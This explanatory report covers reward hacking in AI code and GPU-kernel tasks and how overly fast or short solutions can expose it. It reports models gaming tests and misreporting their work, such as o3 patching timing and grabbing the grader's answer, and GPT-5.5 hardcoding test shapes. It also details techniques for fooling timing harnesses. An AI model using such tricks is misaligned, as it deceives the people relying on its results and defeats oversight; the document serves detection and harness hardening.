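# Abnormally short, fast or cheap solutions as signs of verifier gaming

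## What does it mean to game a verifier, and why might gaming be cheap?

A verifier is an automatic check that passes or fails a solution to a task, or gives it a score. Developers use verifiers to train AI systems that write code or solve problems, and to compare finished systems. Verifier gaming means passing the verifier, or scoring well on it, without doing the intended task. Most researchers call it reward hacking, and some call it specification gaming. A gamed solution usually leaves out part of the work, so engineers sometimes treat a solution that is far shorter, faster or cheaper than expected as a warning sign. This sign can mislead, because skilled programmers also leave out unnecessary work.

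### Training and testing against a verifier

For code, the simplest verifier is a list of tests. Suppose the task is to write a function that sorts numbers. The verifier calls the function on [3, 1, 2], [9, 4] and [5, 8, 5] and compares each result with a stored answer. The harness is the program that runs the solution, checks its output and, where speed matters, times it.

During training, the model writes many solutions to the same task. The harness runs each one, the verifier converts the outcome into a numerical reward, and the training algorithm makes the model more likely to write solutions like those that earned high rewards. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) credits it with the recent progress of reasoning models, which write reasoning text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In *DeepSeek-R1*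 (2025), an early and influential example, the Chinese company DeepSeek ran its model's answers to programming-contest problems against predefined test cases. It didn't use neural reward models (networks that estimate how good an answer is) for reasoning tasks because it had found them prone to reward hacking in large training runs.

A benchmark scores a model the way training does, but doesn't adjust the model afterward. The model earns no reward there, so *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, a 2025 post by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, treats cheating on a benchmark as evidence of what the model learned in training. Later measurements fit that reading. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of open models, with one model in each from before reinforcement learning for reasoning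 and one from after it. In every pair, the later model gamed its tasks more often, by between 32% and 170%.

### Why a pass proves little

Three tests check only three of infinitely many possible lists. *SWE-ABS* (2026) notes that a correct solution must pass the tests, but passing them does not guarantee that the solution is correct. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) warns about even weaker verifiers, which accept printed text as evidence of success.

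How often flawed code passes depends on the tests. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) provides formal specifications for 500 real software issues, so that a proof can cover every input the specification allows. About a quarter of the Claude Opus 4.8 fixes that passed every hidden test were still flawed. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) reports a much lower rate for contest problems, whose setters design tests to catch wrong answers. Of 216 programs that had passed the benchmark's tests, only 4 (1.85%) failed the fuller test suites of the contest site LeetCode. Those suites are a weaker check than a proof, though, because they only add more tests.

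Neither figure is a rate of gaming, because a flawed fix may be an honest mistake. Some cases also fall between an honest mistake and gaming. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) describe a program that solved small inputs properly and printed 0 for all large ones, on the guess that 0 was usually right. They classed such guesswork as undesirable but did not call it reward hacking.

### Hardcoding, stubs, kernels and speedups

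Hardcoding is the simplest form of gaming. The function stores the three test lists with their answers, then looks up its input and returns the stored answer instead of sorting. It passes all three tests but fails on [2, 1].

A stub is a function that has the right name and form but does none of the work, such as a sorting function that returns its input unchanged. Programmers write stubs as placeholders to fill in later. The sorting stub would fail the three tests above. But a weaker verifier that checked only whether the output was in order would accept a stub that always returned an empty list, since an empty list contains nothing out of order.

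Many of the clearest examples of abnormal speed involve kernels. A kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics processor (GPU), for instance to add two arrays of numbers. Engineers usually judge a kernel by its speedup, which is the runtime of a reference program divided by the kernel's runtime. If the reference takes 12 milliseconds and the kernel takes 3, the speedup is 4×. *KernelBench* (2025), a widely used set of kernel tasks, takes its references from PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library.

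A speedup depends on the reference as much as on the kernel. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) let the PyTorch reference use a faster, lower-precision number format and added hidden tests. The average speedup of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fell from 1.43× to 0.88×, which is a slowdown. The hidden tests caught only a small set of shortcuts.

Reported cases of gaming go back more than a decade. Gabor and colleagues recount that GenProg, an early program-repair system, returned an empty list for a sorting task. According to METR, OpenAI's o3 interfered with the timing of its own kernel. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) describes reported speedups above 1000× and kernels that could return cached outputs and still pass.

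### Four ways to measure cost

Runtime is how long the finished solution takes to run, and code length is how many lines or characters it has. Token count and tool-call count measure how the solution was produced. Token count is the amount of text the model produced on the way to its answer, measured in tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. A tool call is a single action, such as opening a file or running the tests, taken by an agent (a model that works in steps). Both counts come from the trajectory, the full record of an agent's messages, tool calls and results on one task.

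An outlier is a solution that falls far below what is expected for its task on one of these four measures. A solution can be an outlier on one measure but not on another. The hardcoded sorting function is both fast and short when it stores three answers. If it stored three thousand, it would still be fast, but it would be longer than any genuine sorting function.

### When cost is the score, and when it is a by-product

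For some tasks low cost is the goal. *AMDKernelVault* (2026), a project that trains models to write kernels for AMD's graphics processors, gives 0.4 points for code that compiles, 1.0 for correct output, and up to 1.5 for speed. For a speedup *s* of at least 1, the speed term is

0.375 × (log₂ *s*)², with a ceiling of 1.5.

A correct kernel that only matches the reference's speed scores 1.4 points in total. A twofold speedup raises the total to about 1.8, and a fourfold speedup reaches the maximum of 2.9. A fake 1000× speedup therefore scores no more than a fake 4× speedup, but either scores about twice as much as a genuine kernel that matches the reference. The cap limits the reward for an extreme speedup but does not establish whether the speedup is real.

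For other tasks, the instruction is only to pass the tests, and the solution's length, speed and compute use are by-products. A sorting function, for example, doesn't have to be short. The only limit, if any, is on time, and finishing well within it earns nothing extra.

*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) describes a benchmark that grades most steps as pass or fail but also includes optimization steps. An optimization step earns a reward of 1 if the output is correct and the solution beats the speedup of a reference solution, and 0 otherwise. While building the benchmark, the team attacked its own verifiers. In one attack, on a function from the encryption library BoringSSL, a cache that returned stored outputs for repeated inputs reached a speedup of 194×, against 38× for the reference solution.

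When solutions are scored on length, runtime or compute, training directly optimizes the number a reviewer would watch, so an extreme value is what success looks like. The 194× result could in principle have come from brilliant engineering. When these measures don't affect the score, the model has no reason to minimize them, so a passing solution that is extremely short or uses very little time or compute is a stronger clue that some of the work was skipped. For the same reason, a gamed solution doesn't need to be short or fast, and many will look ordinary.

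How a task is scored also affects how a reviewer can look for gaming. On tasks with open-ended scores, METR searched for anomalously high results and read those runs by hand. On another set of tasks, many scores were pass or fail, so no result could stand out. There, METR used an LLM judge, a language model asked to decide whether a solution is honest or gamed. Both methods raised so many false alarms that METR used them only to choose which runs a person should read.

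### The omitted-work argument

An unusually short or fast solution can be a sign of gaming because a verifier checks only part of the result of a task. A gamed solution does the work needed to pass the check and skips the rest, which saves time, lines of code, tokens and tool calls. Saving effort may also be the motive for gaming. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) starts from the premise that models exploit a loophole when doing so is easier than solving the task. If that is right, gaming should be most common where it saves the most work.

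The saving has to be a net one, however:

cost of gamed solution = cost of honest solution − work omitted + work spent on gaming.

The last term can be large. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent had to write a C compiler and instead produced a 2,900-line table of stored outputs. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones, which the agent could not see. An earlier attempt in the same run was a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines. The fake was well under half that length, as the argument predicts, but hardly anyone would find 2,900 lines suspiciously short without the genuine version for comparison.

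Gaming sometimes takes more effort than an honest solution. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) asked models to find the rule that separated eastbound trains from westbound ones, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". Some models listed the eastbound trains instead, and the lists passed because the verifier checked only whether the given trains got the right labels. One list ran to ten statements, while a rule like the one about red cars takes a single line. With GPT-5-mini, the number of gamed answers rose from 0 at low reasoning effort to 32 at medium and 84 at high, so a reviewer who looked only at low-effort runs would have found none. Most of the gaming occurred on the harder puzzles, where an honest solution would presumably have taken a lot of effort too. Gaming can therefore take less effort than an honest solution and still take a lot.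 Wang and colleagues add that a model can wrap a shortcut in long, plausible reasoning, which makes the length of a chain of thought a poor measure of the effort behind the answer.

A second weakness of the argument is that good solutions also omit work. To add up the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, a program can perform 999 additions or compute 1,000 × 1,001 / 2. The second version is shorter and faster because it skips nearly all of the first one's work, and the same formula is correct for any other upper limit. Even stored answers can be legitimate. Gabor and colleagues note that precomputing frequent or difficult cases is an ordinary optimization that a naive check could mistake for hardcoding.

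*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) tries to separate hacks from legitimate code in the instructions for its LLM judge. Under those instructions, code that recognizes particular test inputs and returns stored answers is a hack. Memoization, which means keeping a result in case the same input comes up again, is acceptable if it changes no outputs. This rule is sensible when speed isn't being scored, but too permissive when it is. The BoringSSL cache returned correct outputs, but its speedup was worthless because the timing test repeated its inputs, which ordinary encryption seldom does.

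### Counting hits and misses

Positive predictive value and recall measure how well a warning sign works. The first is the share of flagged solutions that are gamed, and the second is the share of gamed solutions that get flagged. Suppose ten solutions passed, four of them gamed and six honest. A reviewer flags the three cheapest, of which two are gamed and the third is honest but uses a better method. The positive predictive value is 2 out of 3, or 67%, and the recall is 2 out of 4, or 50%. If the reviewer instead flags the six cheapest and catches one more gamed solution, recall rises to 75% and positive predictive value falls to 50%.

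Flagging solutions that took unusually little work misses gaming that takes about as much work as an ordinary solution, which lowers recall. Honest solutions that skip work also get flagged, and these false alarms reduce the positive predictive value, the share of flagged solutions that are gamed. That share also falls as gaming becomes rarer.

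## How can a program report less time than it took?

A harness calculates a runtime by subtracting one clock reading from another. The result is right only if the program does all its work between the two readings and doesn't change the clock. A program can appear faster than it is by changing the clock, running work where the clock doesn't record it, reusing results from before the timing began, or delaying work until the timing is over. It can also lower its numerical precision by using fewer bits for each number. The measured time is then correct, but the program has done less work than the task required.

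### How a harness times a kernel

Timing a kernel is harder than timing an ordinary program because two processors are involved. The program runs on the computer's main processor, the CPU. It places work for the GPU in a queue, called a stream, and carries on without waiting for that work to finish. If the harness read the CPU's clock just before and after calling the kernel, it would record little more than the time needed to queue the work, typically a few millionths of a second.

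So the harness puts its time marks into the queue as well. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CUDA-L1*, set out the sequence that KernelBench uses:

1. The harness places a start mark in the stream.
2. It launches the kernel, which joins the stream behind the start mark.
3. It places an end mark behind the kernel.
4. It synchronises, which means that the CPU waits until the GPU has finished all its work.

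The harness then reads how much time passed on the GPU between the two marks. If the GPU reached the start mark at 0 milliseconds and the end mark at 3, the runtime is 3 milliseconds.

*SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) describes a more careful timing harness, which NVIDIA built for a benchmark of 235 kernel tasks. The harness runs each kernel 10 times to warm up the GPU, then times 50 runs. It does this three times and reports the mean. It also fixes the GPU's clock speed and overwrites its cache before every timed run, so that no run benefits from data left by the previous one.

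The harness runs a program repeatedly to get a steadier timing, because a GPU's speed varies from run to run. It checks the output on some runs and times others, so a program can game the timing by doing the work on the checked runs and skipping it on the timed ones.

### Changing the clock

A Python program can replace almost any function while it runs, which programmers call monkey patching. If the harness and the kernel run in the same process, that includes the harness's own functions. Lin and colleagues found submissions that replaced the function that reports the time between the two marks. Even if the marks are correct, the harness receives whatever number the replacement returns. A number close to zero would stand out, but the replacement could avoid this by returning one 20% below the real time.

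The size of the speedup is therefore a poor guide to this kind of gaming. A better clue is the timing function's address in memory, which changes when a program replaces the function. Lin and colleagues compare the addresses of the critical timing functions before and after the kernel runs. The replacement is also visible in the source code, unless the program hides it. Some submissions contained machine code disguised as a text string and loaded it at runtime, so people reading the source couldn't see what it did.

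A harness can also run its clock in a separate process, where the kernel can't patch it. *RealisticTritonBench* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) installs each kernel in the software that serves a language model, and a separate program measures the time from sending a request to receiving the answer. The drawback is that the kernel accounts for only part of that time, so even a large improvement in the kernel may barely change the total.

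In June 2025, METR described a case in which o3 was asked to write a fast kernel. The scoring system compared the kernel's output with a correct answer that it had already computed. o3's program searched back through the chain of function calls that had led to it, found that answer and returned it. It also disabled synchronisation, so the scoring system no longer waited for the GPU and the program appeared to run almost infinitely fast.

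When the program couldn't find a stored answer, it turned synchronisation back on and ran a real kernel, so anyone who tested it outside the scoring system would have seen a working kernel with an ordinary runtime. A large gap between that runtime and the one reported during scoring would have been a strong clue, as would the code that searched the call chain. o3 did not misunderstand the task, since METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention and it answered no every time.

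### Running work on another stream

A GPU can run several streams at once, but KernelBench placed its timing marks in only one of them, so work in the others could go untimed. Li and colleagues discovered this problem while using reinforcement learning to train CUDA-L1, a model that rewrites kernels to make them faster. Of 250 kernels the model generated, 82 (32.8%) created extra streams and ran work there. The overall speedup appeared to be 18×, although the computation was no faster.

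Suppose a kernel needs 3 milliseconds and runs on a second stream. The main stream then holds only the start and end marks, and the GPU might pass them 0.01 milliseconds apart. The harness synchronises after the end mark has recorded its time, and it waits the full 3 milliseconds, so the output is complete and correct when it checks it. Against a 12-millisecond reference, the harness reports a 1,200× speedup instead of 4×. If the kernel moved only half its work to the second stream, the harness would report a much more believable 8×.

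A harness can detect this trick by starting the CPU's clock before the launch and stopping it after synchronisation. The measured time is then about 3 milliseconds, whichever stream did the work. The external clock that Huang and colleagues use works for the same reason. An extreme result like 1,200× may also be physically impossible, so Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* recommends comparing runtimes with hardware limits.

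Li and colleagues found that prompt instructions were not enough to stop the behavior, so they changed the harness to make the main stream wait for all the others before it reaches the end mark. Work can also go untimed if it runs on background CPU threads, so Lin and colleagues monitor the number of threads.

Programmers legitimately use extra streams to run independent pieces of work at the same time. Lin and colleagues nevertheless ban them, accepting that this rules out some honest designs. Gao, Pan and colleagues (2026) also restrict them in *CANN Bench*, a benchmark of kernels for Huawei's Ascend chips, where the software can't yet track every stream reliably. They also guard against kernels that move the calculation to the CPU, and they give credit for speed only when they can see that the submitted kernel ran on the Ascend chip.

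GPU programmers can record a series of operations once and replay the recording, which avoids the delay of launching each operation separately. The recording uses its own stream, and in one of NVIDIA's cases a submission failed to pass that stream to its kernel. The kernel ran once during the recording and filled the output with correct results, but the recording stayed empty. Every timed replay therefore did nothing and left the correct output in place. Lin and colleagues class this as an exploit, though a programmer could make the same mistake by accident.

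### Reusing results from the correctness check

A program can also compute the result once, while the harness is checking the program, and store that result. In the timed runs it returns the stored copy. The clock is accurate, but it measures only the time taken to find and copy an old result.

The program needs a way to detect a repeated input. In the cases that Li and colleagues describe, it checked only the input's memory address, not the numbers stored there. When a new input was stored at an old address, the program returned the old result. This should have failed the correctness check, but the check allows small differences between the output and the expected answer, and in a few cases the old result was close enough to pass.

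This kind of caching can be detected because the first run on an input is slow and later runs are fast, and because the output is wrong when the harness changes the numbers but keeps the same memory address. Lin and colleagues make the cache useless by copying the inputs before every timed run and shifting the memory address by 256 bytes each time. They also check correctness several times on random inputs, because some programs did the calculation properly only until they had passed one check. Gao and colleagues offer a similar second check, which draws new inputs and alters them slightly, but their default leaderboard process does not use it.

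Sometimes the stored result belongs to the harness. After the reference program runs, its memory is freed, but the correct answer may still be in it. A kernel that requests a block of memory and writes nothing to it may receive that block. It then returns the right answer without calculating anything, and the measured time covers only reserving the memory. Tam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness*, prevent this by keeping the reference's output in memory until the check is over. An empty kernel then gets a different block, returns whatever was in it, and fails.

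### Putting the calculation off

GPU programs take in and return tensors, which are arrays of numbers. A program can instead return an object that resembles a tensor but contains only the inputs and a method for calculating the result. Creating this object takes almost no time, and the harness stops the clock before the calculation runs. The calculation runs when the harness compares the object with the expected answer, and the output is correct. According to Li and colleagues, users on the code-sharing site GitHub spotted this trick, which programmers call lazy evaluation.

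The harness can detect the object by inspecting it before stopping the clock, because the object isn't an ordinary tensor and its result isn't stored in memory. Li and colleagues therefore require the output to be a standard tensor on the right device, backed by valid memory. Lin and colleagues use a similar type check.

In a second o3 case from METR, the program never did the calculation. It returned an object with the right shape and number type, which satisfied the harness's simple checks, but the object held only a single element. The program had also defined the object as equal to any tensor, so it passed when the harness compared it with the correct answer. In its explanation, o3 put the execution time at about 0 milliseconds. The checks for lazy evaluation would catch this object too, because it isn't a standard tensor.

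### Lowering the precision

Many tasks specify 32-bit numbers, which are accurate to about seven significant digits. A kernel can convert its inputs to 16-bit numbers, calculate with those, and convert the result back to 32 bits. The output has the right format, but its values are accurate to only about three digits. For example, 0.1 becomes roughly 0.09998.

The clock correctly measures a kernel that uses shorter numbers. The kernel really is faster, because GPUs do arithmetic on shorter numbers more quickly. The gain is largest for matrix multiplication, and much smaller for kernels that spend most of their time moving data. *KernelBench-Verified* reports a speedup of up to 8× from TF32, a reduced-precision mode on NVIDIA's GPUs. Such speedups look ordinary, because the accepted kernels in NVIDIA's benchmark typically ran two to three times as fast as the reference.

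Lower precision causes rounding errors in the output, which the harness catches only if they exceed its tolerance. *KernelBench-Verified* accepts differences of about 0.001 for 32-bit tasks, so an error of 0.00002 in the number 0.1 would easily pass. Lin and colleagues tightened their tolerances to catch more of these cases.

Even a tight tolerance can miss errors that matter later. Huang and colleagues describe a generated kernel that rounded its intermediate sums differently from the original and added them in a varying order. The kernel passed every test when run alone, but inside a language model the tiny errors built up over dozens of layers and thousands of steps, and the model scored worse on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. The error may well have been unintentional, but a deliberate cut in precision could pass the same tests.

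Whether lower precision counts as gaming depends on the rules of the task. Lin and colleagues allow it on some tasks if the input and output formats match and the results stay within tight limits. *KernelBench-Verified* enables TF32 for the reference program because engineers normally have it available. Tam and colleagues forbid kernels from reducing precision at all.

A precision setting can also distort the reference time used to calculate the speedup. Some settings apply to the whole process, so a kernel that changes them can slow down the reference program. If the reference goes from 12 milliseconds to 24 while the kernel stays at 12, the speedup rises from 1× to 2×. Tam and colleagues restore the settings before timing the reference. A sudden increase in the reference time is a sign that something has changed the settings.

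Li and colleagues found that some kernels did less work in a cruder way, by reducing the batch size or other dimensions of the task. The timing was accurate here too, and the evidence of gaming was in the altered settings.

### How common each kind is

NVIDIA's benchmark provides the most detailed counts. Lin and colleagues ran a system of AI agents on all its tasks, and their checks flagged 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total.

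| Kind of gaming | Flagged submissions | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Lowered precision | 259 | 6.4% |
| Changed timing functions | 134 | 3.3% |
| Work on hidden streams | 100 | 2.5% |
| Cached outputs | 67 | 1.6% |
| Other kinds, such as background threads | 29 | 0.7% |

The most common kind, with 44% of the flags, need not produce an extreme time. A reviewer who read only the submissions with very large speedups would probably miss most cases of it. Changed timing functions are the next most common, and they can report any time. Hidden streams and cached outputs are more likely to produce a suspicious runtime near zero, but together they account for only 28% of the flags.

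These are counts of flags, and some of the flagged kernels may have been legitimate. The checks combined automatic tests with an LLM judge, and people reviewed only the kernels that might become new baselines. Mistakes seem most likely in the precision group, where the rules allow some kernels to do things that are forbidden for others. The checks may also have missed tricks that nobody had thought of.

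The rates also depend heavily on the setting. Hidden streams appeared in 2.5% of NVIDIA's submissions but in a third of CUDA-L1's early kernels. Training probably explains much of the difference, since CUDA-L1's model had been earning rewards for the false speedups, while NVIDIA's harness rejected the submissions it caught. METR found gaming of any kind in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks, but o3 gamed the scoring in every run of one task in RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems. This may be because o3 could read the entire scoring function in RE-Bench.

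### What newer models do

The o3 cases date from mid-2025, and newer models still take shortcuts. Tam and colleagues ran their experiments with GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol and the older open model gpt-oss-120b, and report that kernels tried to change the process-wide precision settings. When *KernelBench-Verified* tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in May 2026, the model exploited the test data rather than the timer. The task was to write a kernel for ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. All the test inputs were positive, so the correct output was identical to the input. GPT-5.5's kernel checked whether the input had the shape used in the test and, if so, returned it unchanged, for a reported speedup of 374×.

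Even a perfect timer would not have caught this kernel, because it really did finish that quickly. Testing it on negative inputs exposed it at once, but testing it on inputs of a different shape would not have, because the kernel ran the proper calculation for those.

Other shortcuts by recent models save hardly any time. After adding its hidden tests, *KernelBench-Verified* examined 453 kernels that still beat the reference and confirmed four as hacks, two of which had speedups of only 1.1× and 1.0×. The slower of these two gained about 2% by starting from zeros where the reference generated random numbers. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) reports that during training, some of the model's programs simply called the reference operation they were supposed to replace. Others also passed the result through a custom kernel that only copied it, which made the program appear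 to contain new work. Such programs take about as long as the reference, or slightly longer, so their runtime is not suspicious.

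## When is a runtime too short to be real?

Some reported runtimes are impossible. A GPU can do only so many calculations and move only so much data per second, so every task has a shortest possible runtime on a given chip, which engineers call the speed-of-light bound. A reported runtime below this bound means the kernel skipped work or interfered with the timing, unless whoever calculated the bound overestimated the work. Checking runtimes against the bound also misses a lot of gaming, because most legitimate kernels take much longer than the bound and a faked runtime can stay above it too.

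### Calculating the bound

The speed-of-light bound is the larger of two times:

bound = max(operations ÷ peak operations per second, bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth).

Memory bandwidth is how fast the chip can move data to and from its main memory. The formula uses the larger time, not the sum, because a GPU can fetch the next block of data while it works on the current one, so at best the shorter task adds nothing to the total.

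The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab works through an example in which an H100, an NVIDIA GPU, multiplies two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices in BF16, a 16-bit number format.

- **Arithmetic:** Each entry of the result takes 4,096 multiplications and about as many additions, and there are 4,096 × 4,096 entries. That makes 2 × 4,096³, or about 137 billion operations. The H100's peak for BF16 is about 990 trillion operations per second, so the arithmetic takes at least 0.138 milliseconds.
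- **Memory:** The GPU has to read two matrices and write one. Each holds about 17 million numbers of 2 bytes, so it moves about 100 million bytes in all. At 3.35 trillion bytes per second, this takes about 0.03 milliseconds.

The bound is therefore 0.138 milliseconds. A reviewer can also calculate the speed that a reported time implies. A reported time of 0.05 milliseconds would require about 2,700 trillion operations per second, nearly three times the chip's peak.

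Arithmetic limits the speed here because matrix multiplication uses each number thousands of times. ReLU does only one comparison per number, so its speed is limited by memory. Gao and colleagues found that moving data was the bottleneck in 63% of the 1,060 test cases in their benchmark for Huawei's chips. The memory limit should also expose the ReLU kernel by GPT-5.5 that returned its input unchanged, because a genuine ReLU has to read every number and write back the result, while that kernel moved no data.

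The estimate is optimistic because it assumes that every arithmetic unit is always busy, that the GPU fetches each number only once, and that starting the kernel takes no time. Even well-optimized kernels usually take longer, so the Stanford lab advises a closer look at a kernel that only just reaches the limit. Some kernels may reach it legitimately, though. doubleAI's *WarpSpeed approaches Speed of Light on Blackwell* (2026), a company's report on its own system, describes a kernel that runs essentially at the limit and 14.9 times as fast as an optimized reference.

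### Deriving bounds automatically

Counting operations by hand is manageable for one matrix multiplication, but many real tasks chain several different operations. Huang, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *SOLAR*, call the manual work error-prone and present a tool that does it automatically. Lin and colleagues use the tool to set a bound for each task in NVIDIA's benchmark. It works in three steps:

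1. It runs the PyTorch reference program and records each operation and the shapes of the tensors involved.
2. It rewrites every operation in a common index notation that makes the arithmetic easy to count. A table holds the conversions for known operations. For a new one, a language model writes a conversion, and the tool tests it by comparing its results with PyTorch's.
3. It adds up the operations and the bytes, then divides them by the chip's peak rates.

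The third step leaves out data that can stay on the chip. If a task multiplies two matrices and then adds a third, a good kernel does both in one pass and never sends the product to main memory. A bound that counted this transfer would be too high, and legitimate kernels could beat it. The tool can also account for the chip's limited space, which forces some kernels to fetch the same data more than once. Counting these repeated fetches raises the bound and brings it closer to what a real kernel can achieve.

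Lin and colleagues illustrate the steps with a multiplication and addition from the language model Jamba. The task moves about 126 million bytes and does about 54 billion operations, or 427 per byte. NVIDIA's B200 moves 8 trillion bytes per second, so the memory transfers take 0.016 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes 0.06 milliseconds, which is the lower bound on the runtime because it is the longer of the two.

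Gao and colleagues use a more detailed model for Huawei's Ascend chip, which has six kinds of unit that work at the same time, two for arithmetic and four for moving data. For each way of dividing up the kernel's work, the busiest unit sets the minimum time. The limit is the lowest of these minimums.

### Scoring a kernel against the bound

A kernel's speedup is a poor guide to how close it is to the bound. Across NVIDIA's benchmark, Lin and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.10 on logarithmic scales) between a kernel's speedup over PyTorch and its distance from the bound. A kernel could be 10 times as fast as PyTorch and still take more than 10 times as long as the bound.

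They therefore score each kernel by its position between the bound and a baseline time:

SOL score = (*B* − *L*) / ((*T* − *L*) + (*B* − *L*)),

where *T* is the kernel's runtime, *B* is the baseline's and *L* is the speed-of-light bound. Suppose the bound is 50 microseconds and the baseline takes 100. A kernel that takes 100 microseconds scores 0.5, one that takes 75 scores 0.67, and one that reaches the bound scores 1. A reported time of 10 microseconds gives 50 / (−40 + 50) = 5, which should be impossible on a scale that ends at 1.

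Lin and colleagues audit any runtime below the bound, checking the kernel for gaming and the bound for mistakes. They do the same when the baseline is faster than the bound. Gao and colleagues use the same formula and also send scores above 1 for review. They list three possible explanations: a badly derived limit, an exploit of the measurement, or a gap in their model of the chip.

The score is a poor measure of how far a time falls below the bound. If the baseline took 1,000 microseconds instead of 100, the same impossible time of 10 microseconds would score only 1.04. If the baseline took 80, it would score −3, which looks like a very slow kernel. A reviewer should compare the runtime with the bound directly.

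### Adding a measured floor

The speed-of-light bound leaves out the time a GPU needs to start a kernel, which can be most of the runtime for a short task. Engineers can measure this start-up time and use it as a second lower bound on the runtime.

GPU MODE's *Blackwell NVFP4 Kernel Hackathon*, a contest for GPU programmers, shows why this helps. Its grand prize was for the performance closest to the speed of light. In the round that ran from January 17 to February 13, 2026, contestants had to write a kernel that does several separate matrix multiplications in one call. The GitHub user nataliakokoromyti explained in *Fix batch-and-skip benchmark exploit via per-call timing* that the harness timed 15 calls together and divided the total by 15. A submission could therefore do the work of all 15 calls in a single launch and let the other 14 calls return without doing any work.

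GPU MODE (2026), the online community behind the contest, analyzed one such submission, written by an AI agent, in a post of March 9. The trick made a difference on three of the four test cases:

| Test case | Honest call (µs) | 15 calls merged (µs) | Reported time per call (µs) | False speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39.23 | 345.98 | 23.07 | 1.70× |
| 3 | 21.34 | 126.98 | 8.47 | 2.52× |
| 4 | 18.75 | 72.51 | 4.83 | 3.88× |

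To find out where the gain came from, GPU MODE ran the kernel with different amounts of work, measured in tiles (blocks of the output). One tile took 19.55 microseconds, 16 tiles took 19.74, and 240 tiles took 31.04. Start-up alone therefore took about 19.5 microseconds, and the merged launch had this delay once instead of 15 times.

The submission switched the trick off for the remaining test case, apparently because the agent had worked out that merging the calls would gain very little there. When GPU MODE forced it to merge those calls too, the launch took 13.9 times as long for 15 times the work.

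The reported 4.83 microseconds is only a quarter of the start-up time, so no single launch of this kernel could have finished that quickly. The speed-of-light bound would not have ruled out that time, because the B200 can read the weights for test case 4 in 0.8 microseconds. There are two weight matrices of 4,096 by 1,536 numbers, and each number takes half a byte according to *Optimizing an NVFP4 Group GEMM Kernel on Blackwell*, a contestant's account, so the total is about 6.3 million bytes.

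Including the arithmetic in the lower bound would not have helped. The GPU actually completed all 15 calls in 72.51 microseconds, an average of 4.83 microseconds per call, and a correct lower bound can't be higher than that. Merging calls is a legitimate way to save time when all the inputs are available at once, but the contest was meant to measure how long one call takes on its own.

A measured floor needs a margin for error. The honest call in test case 4 took 18.75 microseconds, slightly less than the start-up time, probably because the two figures come from separate experiments. A floor of 19.5 microseconds would have flagged the honest kernel. A floor of half that value would have let it pass and still caught the false times in test cases 3 and 4. Neither floor would have caught the false time in test case 2, which was 23.07 microseconds.

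The floor is also specific to one kernel design, and another design might start faster. A more general clue is a reading close to the time it takes to launch any kernel. Huang and colleagues, who built RealisticTritonBench, point out that a timer records little more than this launch time when a program hides its work on another stream. If a task should take a millisecond, a reading of a few microseconds suggests that the program did almost nothing while the timer was running.

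The harness also adds its own delay. nataliakokoromyti's proposed fix times each call separately and makes the CPU wait for the GPU between calls. When another contributor tried it on a kernel known to be legitimate, the reading rose from about 23 microseconds to 266, most of it timing overhead. A floor measured in one harness can therefore be far too low or too high for another.

The same contributor suggested a check with less overhead. If the harness supplies new data for every call, a program that merges the calls has to wait until it has received all the inputs and then fill in the earlier outputs. The harness can calculate a short fingerprint of an output when the call returns, and another at the end. If they differ, the program was still writing the output after the call returned. This check raised the honest kernel's measured time only to about 26.6 microseconds.

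Before such floors were common, people had to spot impossible times by eye. METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) describes one result that staff removed by hand because it was "way too fast". The kernel had probably picked up the reference's answer from reused memory. In *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard*, Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues describe the automatic checks they now use for GPU MODE's contests, which combine a cautious physical floor, fixed rules about the code and an LLM judge. In three contests for AMD's chips, the share of hacked submissions fell from 3.45% to 0.37% after they introduced the checks, though the drop can't be attributed to the floor alone.

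### How an honest kernel can beat the bound

A bound's accuracy depends on how accurately the required work is counted. Lin and colleagues warn that their tool uses only the shapes of tensors, not their values. Some benchmark tasks, for example, have a constant output, so a kernel can write the constant without doing the calculation.

Zeros have a similar effect. If half the rows of the first matrix in the H100 example are all zeros, a kernel can skip them and finish the arithmetic in about 0.07 milliseconds, half the supposed minimum. This is legitimate if the kernel checks which rows are zero, because it then works for any input. A kernel that hard-codes where the zeros are in the test data works only on inputs with zeros in the same places.

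A better algorithm can reduce the work much further. Suppose the reference program multiplies two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices, *A* and *B*, and then multiplies the result by a column of numbers, *v*. It needs about 137 billion operations, so its bound on the H100 is again about 0.138 milliseconds. A kernel can instead multiply *B* by *v* first and then *A* by the result. This gives the same answer in exact arithmetic but needs only about 67 million operations. The limit is now the time to read the two matrices, about 0.02 milliseconds. A legitimate kernel could therefore run several times faster than a bound based on the reference's steps.

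Gao and colleagues base their limit on the mathematical definition of each operation instead of a reference program, and they write that no real implementation can beat it. But you can't tell from a definition alone how little computation an operation needs. Even ordinary matrix multiplication can be done with fewer multiplications than the standard method uses, as Volker Strassen showed in 1969. His method needs extra additions and memory, though, so the practical gain on a GPU is often small.

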